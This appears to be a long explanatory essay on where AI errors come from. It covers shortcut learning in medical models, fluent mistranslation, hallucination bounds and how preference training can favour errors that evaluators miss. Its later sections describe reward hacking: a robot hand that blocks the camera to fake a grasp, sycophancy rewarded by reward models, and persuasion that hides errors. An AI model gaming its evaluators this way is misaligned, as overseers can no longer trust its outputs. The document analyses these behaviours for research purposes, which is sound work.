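Researchers have tried to give classifiers something like MYCIN's "unrecognized response". The simplest method is to flag any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) tested it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They noted that a digit classifier can classify random noise as a digit with 91% probability, so the probability alone is a poor guide to whether to trust the answer. Even so, correctly classified inputs tended to get higher probabilities than misclassified or unfamiliar ones, and the method did better than chance on a range of image, text and speech tasks. It would miss the cushion at 99.1%, but it would catch many other unfamiliar pictures.

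Later methods improved on this mainly for inputs that are very unlike the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. One measure was how often a detector rated a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random familiar one. For pictures quite unlike the training classes, the simple method was right about 85% of the time, and the best method that left the trained network unchanged was right about 96% of the time. For new classes that resembled the training classes, the figures were about 76% and 78%. A person glancing at the label would also be least likely to notice a mistake on these similar classes, since a picture of one bird species labeled as another looks fine to most people.

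Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argued that classifiers trained only on familiar categories are inherently ill-suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features separate the two. A picture of an aeroplane may happen to have one of those features, and the network will then confidently classify it as a cat or a dog. Detectors that rely on the network's uncertainty, or on how far an input's features are from those of the training data, therefore measure something related to unfamiliarity but not unfamiliarity itself. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove this mismatch.

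Chatbots that accept pictures avoid part of the problem because they don't have to choose from three labels and can reply that the photograph shows a cushion. The problem remains for specialised classifiers with a fixed list of classes.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

A classifier can also leave its domain when the input looks ordinary. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass around them, which works in typical photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach.

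Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a medical case in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained networks on images from one or two of these sources, then tested them on new images from the same places and from elsewhere. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from elsewhere.

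Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana, so recognising the hospital would greatly help a model predict pneumonia. A network that the researchers trained to identify the source of an image was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, which differs between hospitals.

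Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the 0.931 could come from recognising the hospital. Of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, about 92% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs could give every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly when the first was from Mount Sinai and the second was from the NIH, which happens in 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of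 pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both images are from the same hospital, so their scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for this method.

The researchers also tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training hospitals explained the network's weaker results on Indiana's images. When they resampled the training images so that the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on those from its own hospitals. When they made the rate at one hospital ten times the rate at the other, the shortcut improved the network's results on images from its own hospitals, which is the test its developers would normally run, but not on Indiana's.

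These were research models, so no patient depended on them, but a hospital could plausibly have bought one. A radiologist who disagreed with the network about an X-ray would have learned only that it was wrong about that X-ray. The evidence that it was recognising hospitals came from comparing thousands of results across institutions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outsiders tested it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model, offered by Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, calculated a risk score every 15 minutes from the data in a patient's record. It was a regression formula whose weights, like a neural network's, came from past examples. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

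Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. Using only the scores from before the onset of sepsis, since a later warning is of little use, they found an AUC of 0.63.

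Hospitals choose the score at which Epic's sepsis model raises an alert. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%). Doctors had already spotted many of those 843, and only 183 of them were patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

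Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures probably came from timing. When Wong and colleagues also included scores from the three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80. By then, doctors may have ordered tests or started treatment, and the record would reflect their suspicions. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before using the model, and revised the model the following year.

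A false alert is annoying, but staff discover the error when they go to the bedside and find no sepsis. When the software misses a case, it produces no alert, so the patient looks the same on the screen as one who is well. Doctors find out when the patient gets worse, but by then they are busy treating someone who is very sick, and nothing prompts them to record a software failure. To count the missed cases, somebody has to go back through the records.

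### When people could check the answer

These cases suggest that people noticed older systems' failures only when they could check the answer at a glance. Anyone can see that a Chevrolet doesn't have measles or that a panda has been labeled a gibbon, but nobody can tell just by looking at a sepsis score of 4 that it should have been 8.

But errors can come to light even when the output can't be checked quickly. R1, later called XCON, was an expert system that turned customers' orders for VAX computers into complete lists and diagrams of parts for the Digital Equipment Corporation. A typical VAX had about 90 components, too many for anyone to check at a glance, but a wrong configuration could still come to light when a missing part delayed an order. Bobrow and colleagues describe how the company sorted the reported problems into wrong descriptions of parts, wrong rules, missing rules, faulty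 input and confusion by the person complaining. A particular person was responsible for fixing each genuine problem. The system grew from about 750 rules to about 3,500, and came to handle more than 97% of VAX orders.

It was crucial here that each answer could be checked against what actually happened, and that somebody was there to check it. A sepsis prediction can also be checked against what happens to the patient, but treatment affects that outcome. The mistake in the imaginary car loan would also show up, perhaps years later, if the borrower stopped paying. By then it would take some effort to connect the bad debt with an age of 18 on the application form.

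People can also see a system's mistakes without understanding what causes them. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs with snow behind every wolf and no husky. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had influenced the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students could easily check each answer, but the shortcut was harder to see because it was a pattern across answers.

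So the explanation holds for single answers, but discovering a system's general weakness depends more on someone collecting and comparing its results. The sepsis model's errors stayed hidden even though nobody had trained it on doctors' reactions to its alerts. As far as the Michigan study shows, its misses were not concentrated where doctors were least likely to look.

The pneumonia networks come closer to what people suspect of RLHF, because an incomplete check helped determine where their errors ended up. Training rewarded any feature that predicted the labels at two hospitals, and relying on those features also raised scores in a test at the same two hospitals. The resulting errors appeared only at a hospital outside the test. However, the check used X-ray labels and did not measure whether anyone found the networks' answers convincing.

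## Fluent errors in translation and language models before preference training

Around 2016, machine translation switched to a new method whose mistakes often read fluently, while the older method's mistakes had usually been obvious in the text. Both methods learn from existing human translations, and the standard versions at the time were not trained on people's ratings of their output. Imitating human writing is therefore enough to produce fluent errors, so the fluency of a chatbot's mistakes is poor evidence that RLHF caused them.

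### From broken sentences to smooth ones

The older method, phrase-based statistical translation, learns a table of short phrases and their translations. To translate a sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, looks each one up, and searches for a combination and order that score well. Part of that score comes from a simple language model that estimates how likely each word is given the few words before it. A word missing from the table goes into the output untranslated.

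A neural translation system processes the whole source sentence and then writes the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It is a next-word predictor that uses the source as well as everything it has written so far. When the source is unlike anything in the training text, it does little to guide the prediction. The words already written still narrow down what can come next, so the system can produce a fluent sentence about a different subject from the source.

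Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system to translate German into English, each on one type of text, and tested them on the other types as well. One test sentence, from film subtitles, was "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you").

| Training text | Neural output | Phrase-based output |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
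| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |

A reader who knows no German can see that "Schaue by dich around" is a failed translation, but has no reason to doubt "Take heed of your own souls". The stray German words alert the reader to a failure, as MYCIN's "unrecognized response" did, although nobody designed them as a warning. The pattern has exceptions. Nobody would accept "Sughum gravecorn", and "And you see" is a phrase-based error that reads well.

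The neural systems' mistakes were harder to notice, and outside their training domain their translations were usually also worse than those of the phrase-based systems. This was measured with BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. On legal text, the neural system trained on medical text scored 3.9, while its phrase-based counterpart scored 10.2.

Silent failures also happened on ordinary news text. Koehn and Knowles compared how a neural and a phrase-based system with the same BLEU score on news translated words that were absent from their training data. In a sentence about police closing in on a man, the phrase-based system left the unknown verb untranslated, as "police einkesselte him", while the neural system wrote "police stabbed him". The neural system splits rare words into smaller pieces, so it can nearly always produce a translation.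 This usually helps, and it translated 60.1% of the unknown words correctly, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system. But it also dropped an estimated 5.9% of source words, compared with 3.5%, and a reader who sees only a smooth translation can't tell that a word is missing.

More training data made the neural errors rarer and harder to spot. Koehn and Knowles trained neural English–Spanish systems on different amounts of text and had them translate "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". The system trained on about 377,000 words produced Spanish that meant roughly "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With about six million words, the system got nearly everything right but called the strategy Syrian instead of Republican. With twice that amount, it translated the phrase correctly. Anyone who knew that the article was about an American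 election would reject the first translation but might miss the error in the second.

### How often fluent output has the wrong meaning

Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, counted translations that could pass as human writing but did not preserve the meaning. They built 36 systems to translate into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian, with three phrase-based and three neural systems for each language. The systems were trained on general text, TED talk transcripts, or both. All translated the same 1,982 segments of TED talks, usually single sentences.

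With more than 71,000 translations to assess, the researchers used automatic scores instead of readers. One score estimated fluency from how probable the words were in English, and two others compared the translation with a human one. By this measure, every system produced fluent but inadequate translations for fewer than 2% of segments. Neural systems had consistently higher rates than phrase-based ones, especially among systems with low BLEU scores. A neural system trained on general text to translate Chinese had the highest rate. Given a sentence about crows teaching their young, it wrote "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". Further training on TED talks lowered the rates.

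The neural systems also had the higher BLEU score in all 18 comparisons between systems with the same language and training text. They translated better overall but produced more fluent errors per 100 segments. The change of method, which involved no preference training, must have created new fluent errors, because removing obvious errors alone would have left the number of fluent ones unchanged.

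The 2% figure could be too high or too low. The fluency score let through many sentences that people found disfluent, which inflates the count. But the researchers set the threshold for inadequacy to catch translations about as unrelated to the original as a randomly chosen sentence, so an error like "Police stabbed him", which shares most of its words with a correct translation, would probably not have counted.

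Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, found a similar figure for a different set of systems, using human ratings of translations submitted to WMT16, a 2016 machine translation competition. They classed 434 of 43,911 segments (0.99%) as misleading, that is, fluent but wrong in meaning.

### Readers who then saw the right translation

Martindale and Carpuat also tested how such errors affect people's trust. They recruited adults in the United States through a survey company and showed them five news translations, supposedly from a single system. For each one, participants read the machine translation, answered a question about its meaning, and rated their trust in the translation and in the system. They then saw a human translation of the same passage and reported whether their opinion had changed.

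The first three translations and the fifth were good and the same for everyone. For the fourth, three groups saw different translations of the same passage. A control group of 29 people saw another good translation, 32 people saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw a misleading one. These counts include only people who qualified, mainly by answering the comprehension questions correctly. For the misleading translation, the "correct" answer was the one that matched the machine's version, so everyone counted in that group had taken in the wrong meaning. The researchers had to ignore the question about the disfluent translation because half of the people who got all the others right got it wrong.

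In the disfluent group, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 after the third translation to 2.31 after the fourth, then recovered as soon as participants saw the good fifth translation. In the group that saw the misleading translation, trust in the system fell by an average of only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the change in the control group. Their trust in the misleading translation itself averaged 3.00 before they saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards.

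People unsurprisingly trusted a fluent translation when they had nothing to compare it with, but oddly, they hardly rated it lower after seeing the correct one. Martindale and Carpuat had expected misleading translations to damage trust more than disfluent ones, but could not confirm this.

One possible explanation is that some participants didn't notice the contradiction. The researchers never asked them what the human translation meant. The study was also a small pilot, with one example of each kind of error and nothing at stake for the reader. With 28 people in a group, it could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. Trust also dipped in all three groups at the third translation, which raters had classed as good but participants apparently found confusing. That fits the main result, since participants trusted the system less when a translation was hard to read, even though it was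 accurate.

### Why predicting text produces plausible falsehoods

A translation system has a source text to be faithful to, but a base model can write about anything. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argues mathematically that a base model will make things up even if its training text contains no errors. The argument applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. The paper's example is a post about what somebody had for lunch, where and why. A fact such as 572 being less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

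Suppose a sample of ten statements contains one statement four times, another three times, and three more once each. A statement drawn at random from the sample has a 3 in 10 chance of appearing nowhere else in it, which suggests that about 30% of further statements from the same source would be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, and it works well for large samples whatever the source.

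A model that matches its source should therefore give about 30% of its probability to statements that are missing from its training text. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones. There are far more false statements about people's lunches than true ones, so nearly everything the model generates from that 30% will be false.

Kalai and Vempala turned this into a lower bound. In the simplest version, with at least 99% probability,

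rate of false statements ≥ m − c − 300(T/F) − 7/√n.

Here m is the share of training statements that occur exactly once, c is the model's miscalibration, T/F is the ratio of true to false statements among the plausible ones, and n is the number of training statements. A model is calibrated here if the statements it gives a certain probability have that same average frequency in real text. Suppose there are a million training statements, 200,000 of which occur once, and a million false statements for every true one. The last two terms of the bound are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model states falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time. If c is 0.1, the bound falls to 9.3%.

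The bound concerns how often a model is wrong, and Kalai and Vempala assume that its statements are plausible. They explain this plausibility by comparing newer models with old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two. Trigram models were well calibrated about single words but mostly wrote gibberish, so nobody worried about their inventing facts. A model has to imitate text well before its false statements look like true ones. Translation changed in much the same way when neural systems replaced phrase-based ones.

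Experiments support the link between false statements and facts that occur only once in the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of training records that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also trained small neural language models on made-up biographies, using only next-word prediction, and these too made fewer false statements when fewer facts occurred only once. Repeating 5% of the training examples several times made one model less calibrated and cut its false statements by about 40%, as one would expect from the formula.

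The weakest assumption in the argument is that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that this would make it practically impossible for a model to discover anything. In science, known patterns make some untested claims much more likely than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Including more facts that occurred only once in training led the models to make more correct proposals that they could not have copied. If half of a model's educated guesses are true, they contain about as many discoveries as false statements. This softens the conclusion for subjects with patterns to learn, but not much for arbitrary facts such as what someone ate for lunch.

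The argument also doesn't make falsehoods unavoidable for every system. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a program that used a list of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never invent anything. The paper partly blames tests that reward guessing for the survival of invented facts after later training. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under similar assumptions, a model that produces statements from outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated.

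### Galactica and TruthfulQA

Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in November 2022, is a well-known example of a model that produced plausible falsehoods without RLHF. According to *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), Meta trained it by next-word prediction on 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from scientific papers. Tasks such as questions with answers made up 0.3% of the training text, so it was not quite a pure base model. But Taylor and colleagues left instruction tuning to later work, and their account of the training includes no step in which people compared or rated the model's replies.

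Meta put a demo of Galactica online on 15 November and took it down two days later, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) describes an outcry over output that sounded plausible but was wrong. The Decoder's *Danger to science* reports both gross errors and small ones, such as an incorrect date or reference. An MIT Technology Review article, reposted by World Culture Pictorial, describes invented papers credited to real authors and an encyclopedia entry on the history of bears in space. The article adds that fiction like the bear entry is easy to spot, but that spotting it is harder when readers don't know the subject.

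Galactica's design made it particularly easy for the model to invent references, because its developers represented each cited paper by its title rather than by a code. Titles gave more accurate citations overall, although smaller models were more prone to making them up. Kalai and Vempala's argument does not explain these inventions very well, because most papers are mentioned many times, in other papers and on their authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

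The Galactica episode is good evidence that this kind of error existed before preference training became common. We can't estimate the error rate from it, because the examples came from people who were looking for mistakes and shared the most striking ones. Those people recognized the errors, and nobody counted how many other users believed them.

TruthfulQA is a more systematic test. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and finance, and many invite a popular misconception. Lin and colleagues, who created it, tested mostly base models, such as GPT-3, and found that larger models tended to give fewer truthful answers. This is likely because larger models are better at imitating human writing, including the false beliefs it expresses.

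Later results make the effect of size less clear. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Taylor and colleagues found that the three smallest Galactica models each chose the true answer 19% of the time, and the two largest 24% and 26%. OPT and BLOOM, general base models larger than any version of Galactica, scored 21% and 19%. Size helped slightly within the Galactica family, but all the scores were low. Taylor and colleagues had carefully selected their training text, so they took the low scores as a sign that bad data alone could not explain the problem. All of these models are now old, and their scores don't show how current ones would do.

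Misconceptions make it especially hard to identify errors caused by RLHF. An invented lunch is plausible because it resembles real lunches, but a reader may already believe a popular myth. A base model that repeats myths will therefore make errors where ordinary readers are least able to catch them, although nobody trained it on readers' reactions. RLHF can even reduce such errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it has made models less likely to repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

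### What imitation leaves unexplained

Fluent, plausible errors therefore don't by themselves show that a model had preference training. Neural translation systems were making fluent errors by 2017, and Galactica made plausible ones without training on human ratings. Even if a model's errors tend to occur where most people are ignorant or mistaken, it could have learned them by imitating what most people write.

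Imitation is a much poorer explanation for errors that are tailored to get past a particular evaluator's checks. The neural system that translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls" would have given the same translation to a German speaker, who would have rejected it immediately. Its training score depended on existing translations, so the score would have been the same if every future user had known both languages.

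In Wen and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, the training score depended only on the two easiest tests. A base model might write a program that passes those two and fails the rest, simply because the rest are harder. But nothing in next-word prediction would make this happen more often after someone chose those two tests as the check, or make the model's programs fail different tests when the check changed.

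The distinction is less sharp than that example suggests, because people also write for evaluators. Training text contains essays by students who hadn't read the book and code written to get past a reviewer. A base model can imitate both, so it could pick up general ways of satisfying a hurried reader. But it could not adapt to a check unlike any in its training text, so errors that fit such a check would need another explanation.

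## Why training for approval could favour errors that pass inspection

Selection alone could produce errors that pass a particular evaluator's checks, even if nobody intends this and the model has no understanding of the evaluator. Evaluators tend to miss the same kinds of error each time. Preference training makes the outputs they approve of more common, so it should remove the errors they catch and keep or even multiply the ones they miss.

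OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. People watched pairs of short video clips of its attempts and picked the one that came closer to the goal. Instead of grasping the object, the robot learned to block the camera's view of it with its hand. From that angle, this looked like a real grasp, so the evaluators approved of it. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

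### Evaluators can only reward what they can see

The method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, usually took three to five seconds over each pair, and had instructions to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". The usual scoring rules for the simulated robots in the study penalise large torques (twisting forces at the joints). Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because people can't see torque in a video. A robot trained on the contractors' choices could therefore strain its joints without losing approval.

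Developers can answer that they should use human approval where people can see what matters, and the 2017 results support this. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, although a good backflip is hard to define in code. Where people can't see enough, developers can give them better tools, such as the white lines. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post that collects criticisms of the method, suggests using AI models to help people find flaws.

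The argument therefore applies only to tasks where evaluators can't check everything that matters. These include much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as summarising long documents or writing programs too big to read through. A tool like the white lines also helps only with a problem that somebody has already noticed. The researchers must have found out that the hand was holding nothing before they decided to add the lines.

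### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Missed errors do little harm to training if evaluators miss them at random. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random on any comparison. Someone who would otherwise always prefer clip A then picks it 95% of the time, so A still gets the higher score. Random mistakes mainly mean that developers need more comparisons. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as error-free ones to equally useful.

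Averaging ratings from many evaluators removes individual quirks but not the mistakes they share. If evaluators never check quotations, a misquotation gets the same approval as an accurate quotation in every comparison, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes a claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". This describes some of their errors but not all, since people also get tired and click the wrong button. Some shared mistakes are well established. Shaw and Nave's puzzles, for example, each had one wrong answer that tempted many people, and whole populations believe the same popular myths. The argument requires only that raters miss some errors in predictable ways, though it is stronger the more errors they miss this way.

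### Fresh feedback fixes some problems and reinforces others

A reward model can differ from the people it imitates, so training can exploit its errors as well as theirs. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not score, so the same rally could repeat forever. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

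Collecting more human comparisons can correct the endless rally, because anyone watching can see that nobody is scoring. It would not have corrected the robot hand, because evaluators using the same camera angle would have kept approving a hand in front of the object, and a perfectly accurate reward model would have learned to do the same. Making a reward model imitate the evaluator more closely removes only the errors that the evaluator can detect.

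### Where training would end up

During the reinforcement learning stage, training tries to raise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If it succeeded perfectly, the result would be

π*(y given x) = π_start(y given x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

As before, x is the prompt, y is a reply, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and π_start is the probability under the starting model. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to replies, and π* is the probability under the best possible policy. The constant e is about 2.718. Z(x) is the sum of π_start · e^(r/β) over all possible replies to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

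To see why this is the best policy, take the average of the training objective over a policy's replies. With a little algebra, it becomes

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*),

where KL is the measure of distance introduced earlier. The first term is the same for every policy. The distance is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, although their β is the inverse of the one here. They point out that the result describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, which real training only approximates. It is still a useful guide to the direction of change. A reply's new probability depends only on its old probability and its reward, so whether the reply is true affects the change only through the reward.

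Suppose that 50% of a model's replies to a question are correct, 40% contain errors the evaluator detects, and 10% contain errors the evaluator misses. Approved replies get a reward of 1 and rejected replies get 0. If β is about 0.455, then e^(1/β) is 9, so training multiplies the weight of every approved reply by nine. The weights become 450, 40 and 90, and dividing each by their total of 580 gives 77.6% correct replies, 6.9% with detectable errors and 15.5% with undetectable errors.

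Training has more than halved the error rate, from 50% to 22.4%, but the share of errors that go undetected has risen from 20% to 69%. The number of undetected errors has also risen, from 10 to 15.5 per 100 replies, because the probability that detected errors lost went to both correct replies and undetected errors. So a rise in undetected errors doesn't by itself show that the model has learned any new way to mislead.

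If the evaluator instead missed a fifth of wrong replies at random, the reward model would learn that wrong replies of every kind are approved about 20% of the time. With an average reward of 0.2, their weight would grow by a factor of only 9^0.2, or about 1.55. After training, 14.7% of replies would be wrong, and the evaluator would miss a fifth of those, or 2.9 per 100 replies. Undetected errors would fall by about 70%, and their share of all errors would stay at 20%.

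### Three outcomes with the same false positive rate

In the example with systematic misses, training doesn't change the share of approved replies that are wrong. It is 16.7% both before training (10 out of 60) and afterwards (90 out of 540). Someone who acts only on approved replies gets more of them, and each is as reliable as before.

For a single question, the share of approved replies that are wrong rises only if some wrong answers earn more reward than right ones. That could easily happen, since a correct answer may need awkward qualifications that a wrong one can leave out. Suppose that correct replies get a reward of 0.8 and undetected errors still get 1. The wrong share then rises to 23.7%, and stronger training would raise it further. If a full point of reward multiplied a reply's weight by 100 instead of nine, the share would be about 33%, and with a factor of a million it would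 be 76%.

The share of undetected errors can also rise across a set of questions even when evaluators have no preference for wrong answers. Suppose the model always answers half of the questions correctly and always gets the other half wrong, and evaluators detect 80% of its errors. Its replies again start out 50% correct, 40% detectably wrong and 10% undetectably wrong. But the model gives no correct replies to the hard questions for training to favour, so any fall in detected errors is matched by an equal rise in undetected ones.

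| | Correct | Detectably wrong | Undetectably wrong | Undetected share of errors | Wrong share of approved replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| After training, equal reward for all approved replies | 77.6% | 6.9% | 15.5% | 69% | 16.7% |
| After training, higher reward for undetected errors | 69.0% | 9.5% | 21.4% | 69% | 23.7% |
| After training, half the questions too hard for the model | 50% | 15.4% | 34.6% | 69% | 40.9% |

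After training, the false positive rate, which is the share of errors that go undetected, is 69% in all three cases. In one case the model has become much more accurate, and its approved replies are as reliable as they were before training. In another it is no more accurate than before, and two in five of its approved replies are wrong.

The last row also suggests that the effect should be strongest on questions at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, and weak where the model is nearly always right. Admitting ignorance would help on the hard questions only if evaluators rewarded it about as well as a convincing wrong answer.

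### How often rewards favour the wrong answer

Shapira and colleagues showed that, in general, this kind of training makes a flaw more common exactly when replies with the flaw have a higher average weight, e^(r/β), than replies without it. In the first example above, undetected errors become more common because they have a weight of 9, while all other replies have an average weight of about 5.4. That average is lower because many of the other replies are errors that the evaluator rejects. If the flawed replies have the lower average weight, the same training makes the flaw rarer.

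Researchers tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that accepted the mistake got the higher average score.

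Next, the researchers had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the rest. The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so selecting by score often helped. The 30% to 40% figure reflects how the reward models scored replies rather than how chatbots behave, since the researchers instructed the model to write both kinds of reply.

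A reward model can give a higher average reward to the kind of reply that loses most comparisons. Suppose raters compare an agreeable wrong reply with ten corrections. They prefer the wrong reply to nine of the corrections by 60% to 40%, but prefer the tenth correction by 99% to 1%. The wrong reply wins 54% of all comparisons, yet under the standard formula for reward models the corrections have the higher average reward, because the one large defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins. A few very clear corrections can therefore do a lot to favour correct replies, at least when training pressure is mild. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring replies of each kind matter most, and a few exceptionally appealing wrong ones could lead training to favour errors instead.

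### Whether the lessons carry over

The worked examples treat detected and undetected errors as separate groups, each with its own reward. But training changes a network's weights, and the same weights help to produce all of its replies. A model that learns not to invent references that raters check may also invent fewer of the references they don't check. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because training could then remove errors that no evaluator saw.

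There is good experimental evidence that training a model to behave well in some situations improves its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of training for traits such as truthfulness, humility about what one knows and openness to correction to an otherwise ordinary OpenAI training run. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, but without the added data. The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, honesty and cheating on tasks. Many of the evaluations used subjects and grading methods that were not part of the training. When the researchers trained for good behaviour only in conversations about health, the model also behaved better on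 other subjects.

Bad habits can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated settings. If evaluators often reward confident answers that happen to be wrong, a model could learn to sound confident everywhere, including on questions where an evaluator would have caught the error. The habits that carry over depend on what the feedback consistently rewards. The OpenAI experiment used scenarios designed to test honesty under pressure, which teach honesty much more directly than asking people which of two replies they prefer. It shows that the selection effect can be overcome, but is weaker evidence of the net effect of ordinary preference data.

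### Filtering and learning to persuade

Selecting replies for approval can raise the undetected share of errors without changing the model. Suppose the model from the first example writes four replies to each question, and the user sees one that the evaluator approves. The evaluator rejects all four only 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴), so users get a correct reply 81.2% of the time, an undetected error 16.2% of the time and a detectable error 2.6% of the time. Undetected errors now make up 86% of the errors users see, although the model would have made all of those errors without the selection.

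A model that learns to persuade can also win approval for errors that the evaluator would otherwise have caught. For example, it might learn to add precise statistics to every answer because replies with statistics win more approval. If this habit hid half of the detectable errors in the example, the model would start with 20% detectable and 30% undetectable errors. Training with the same ninefold weight would then leave 36.5% of all replies undetectably wrong, compared with 15.5% from filtering alone, and 37.5% of approved replies would be wrong.

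The robot hand shows how training can build such a habit from random movements. Some of the early movements presumably put the hand in front of the object by chance. Those clips looked a little better than the rest, so training made such movements more common until the robot reliably blocked the view. This was a general method of appearing to succeed, but nothing in the procedure required the robot to represent the evaluator or the camera.

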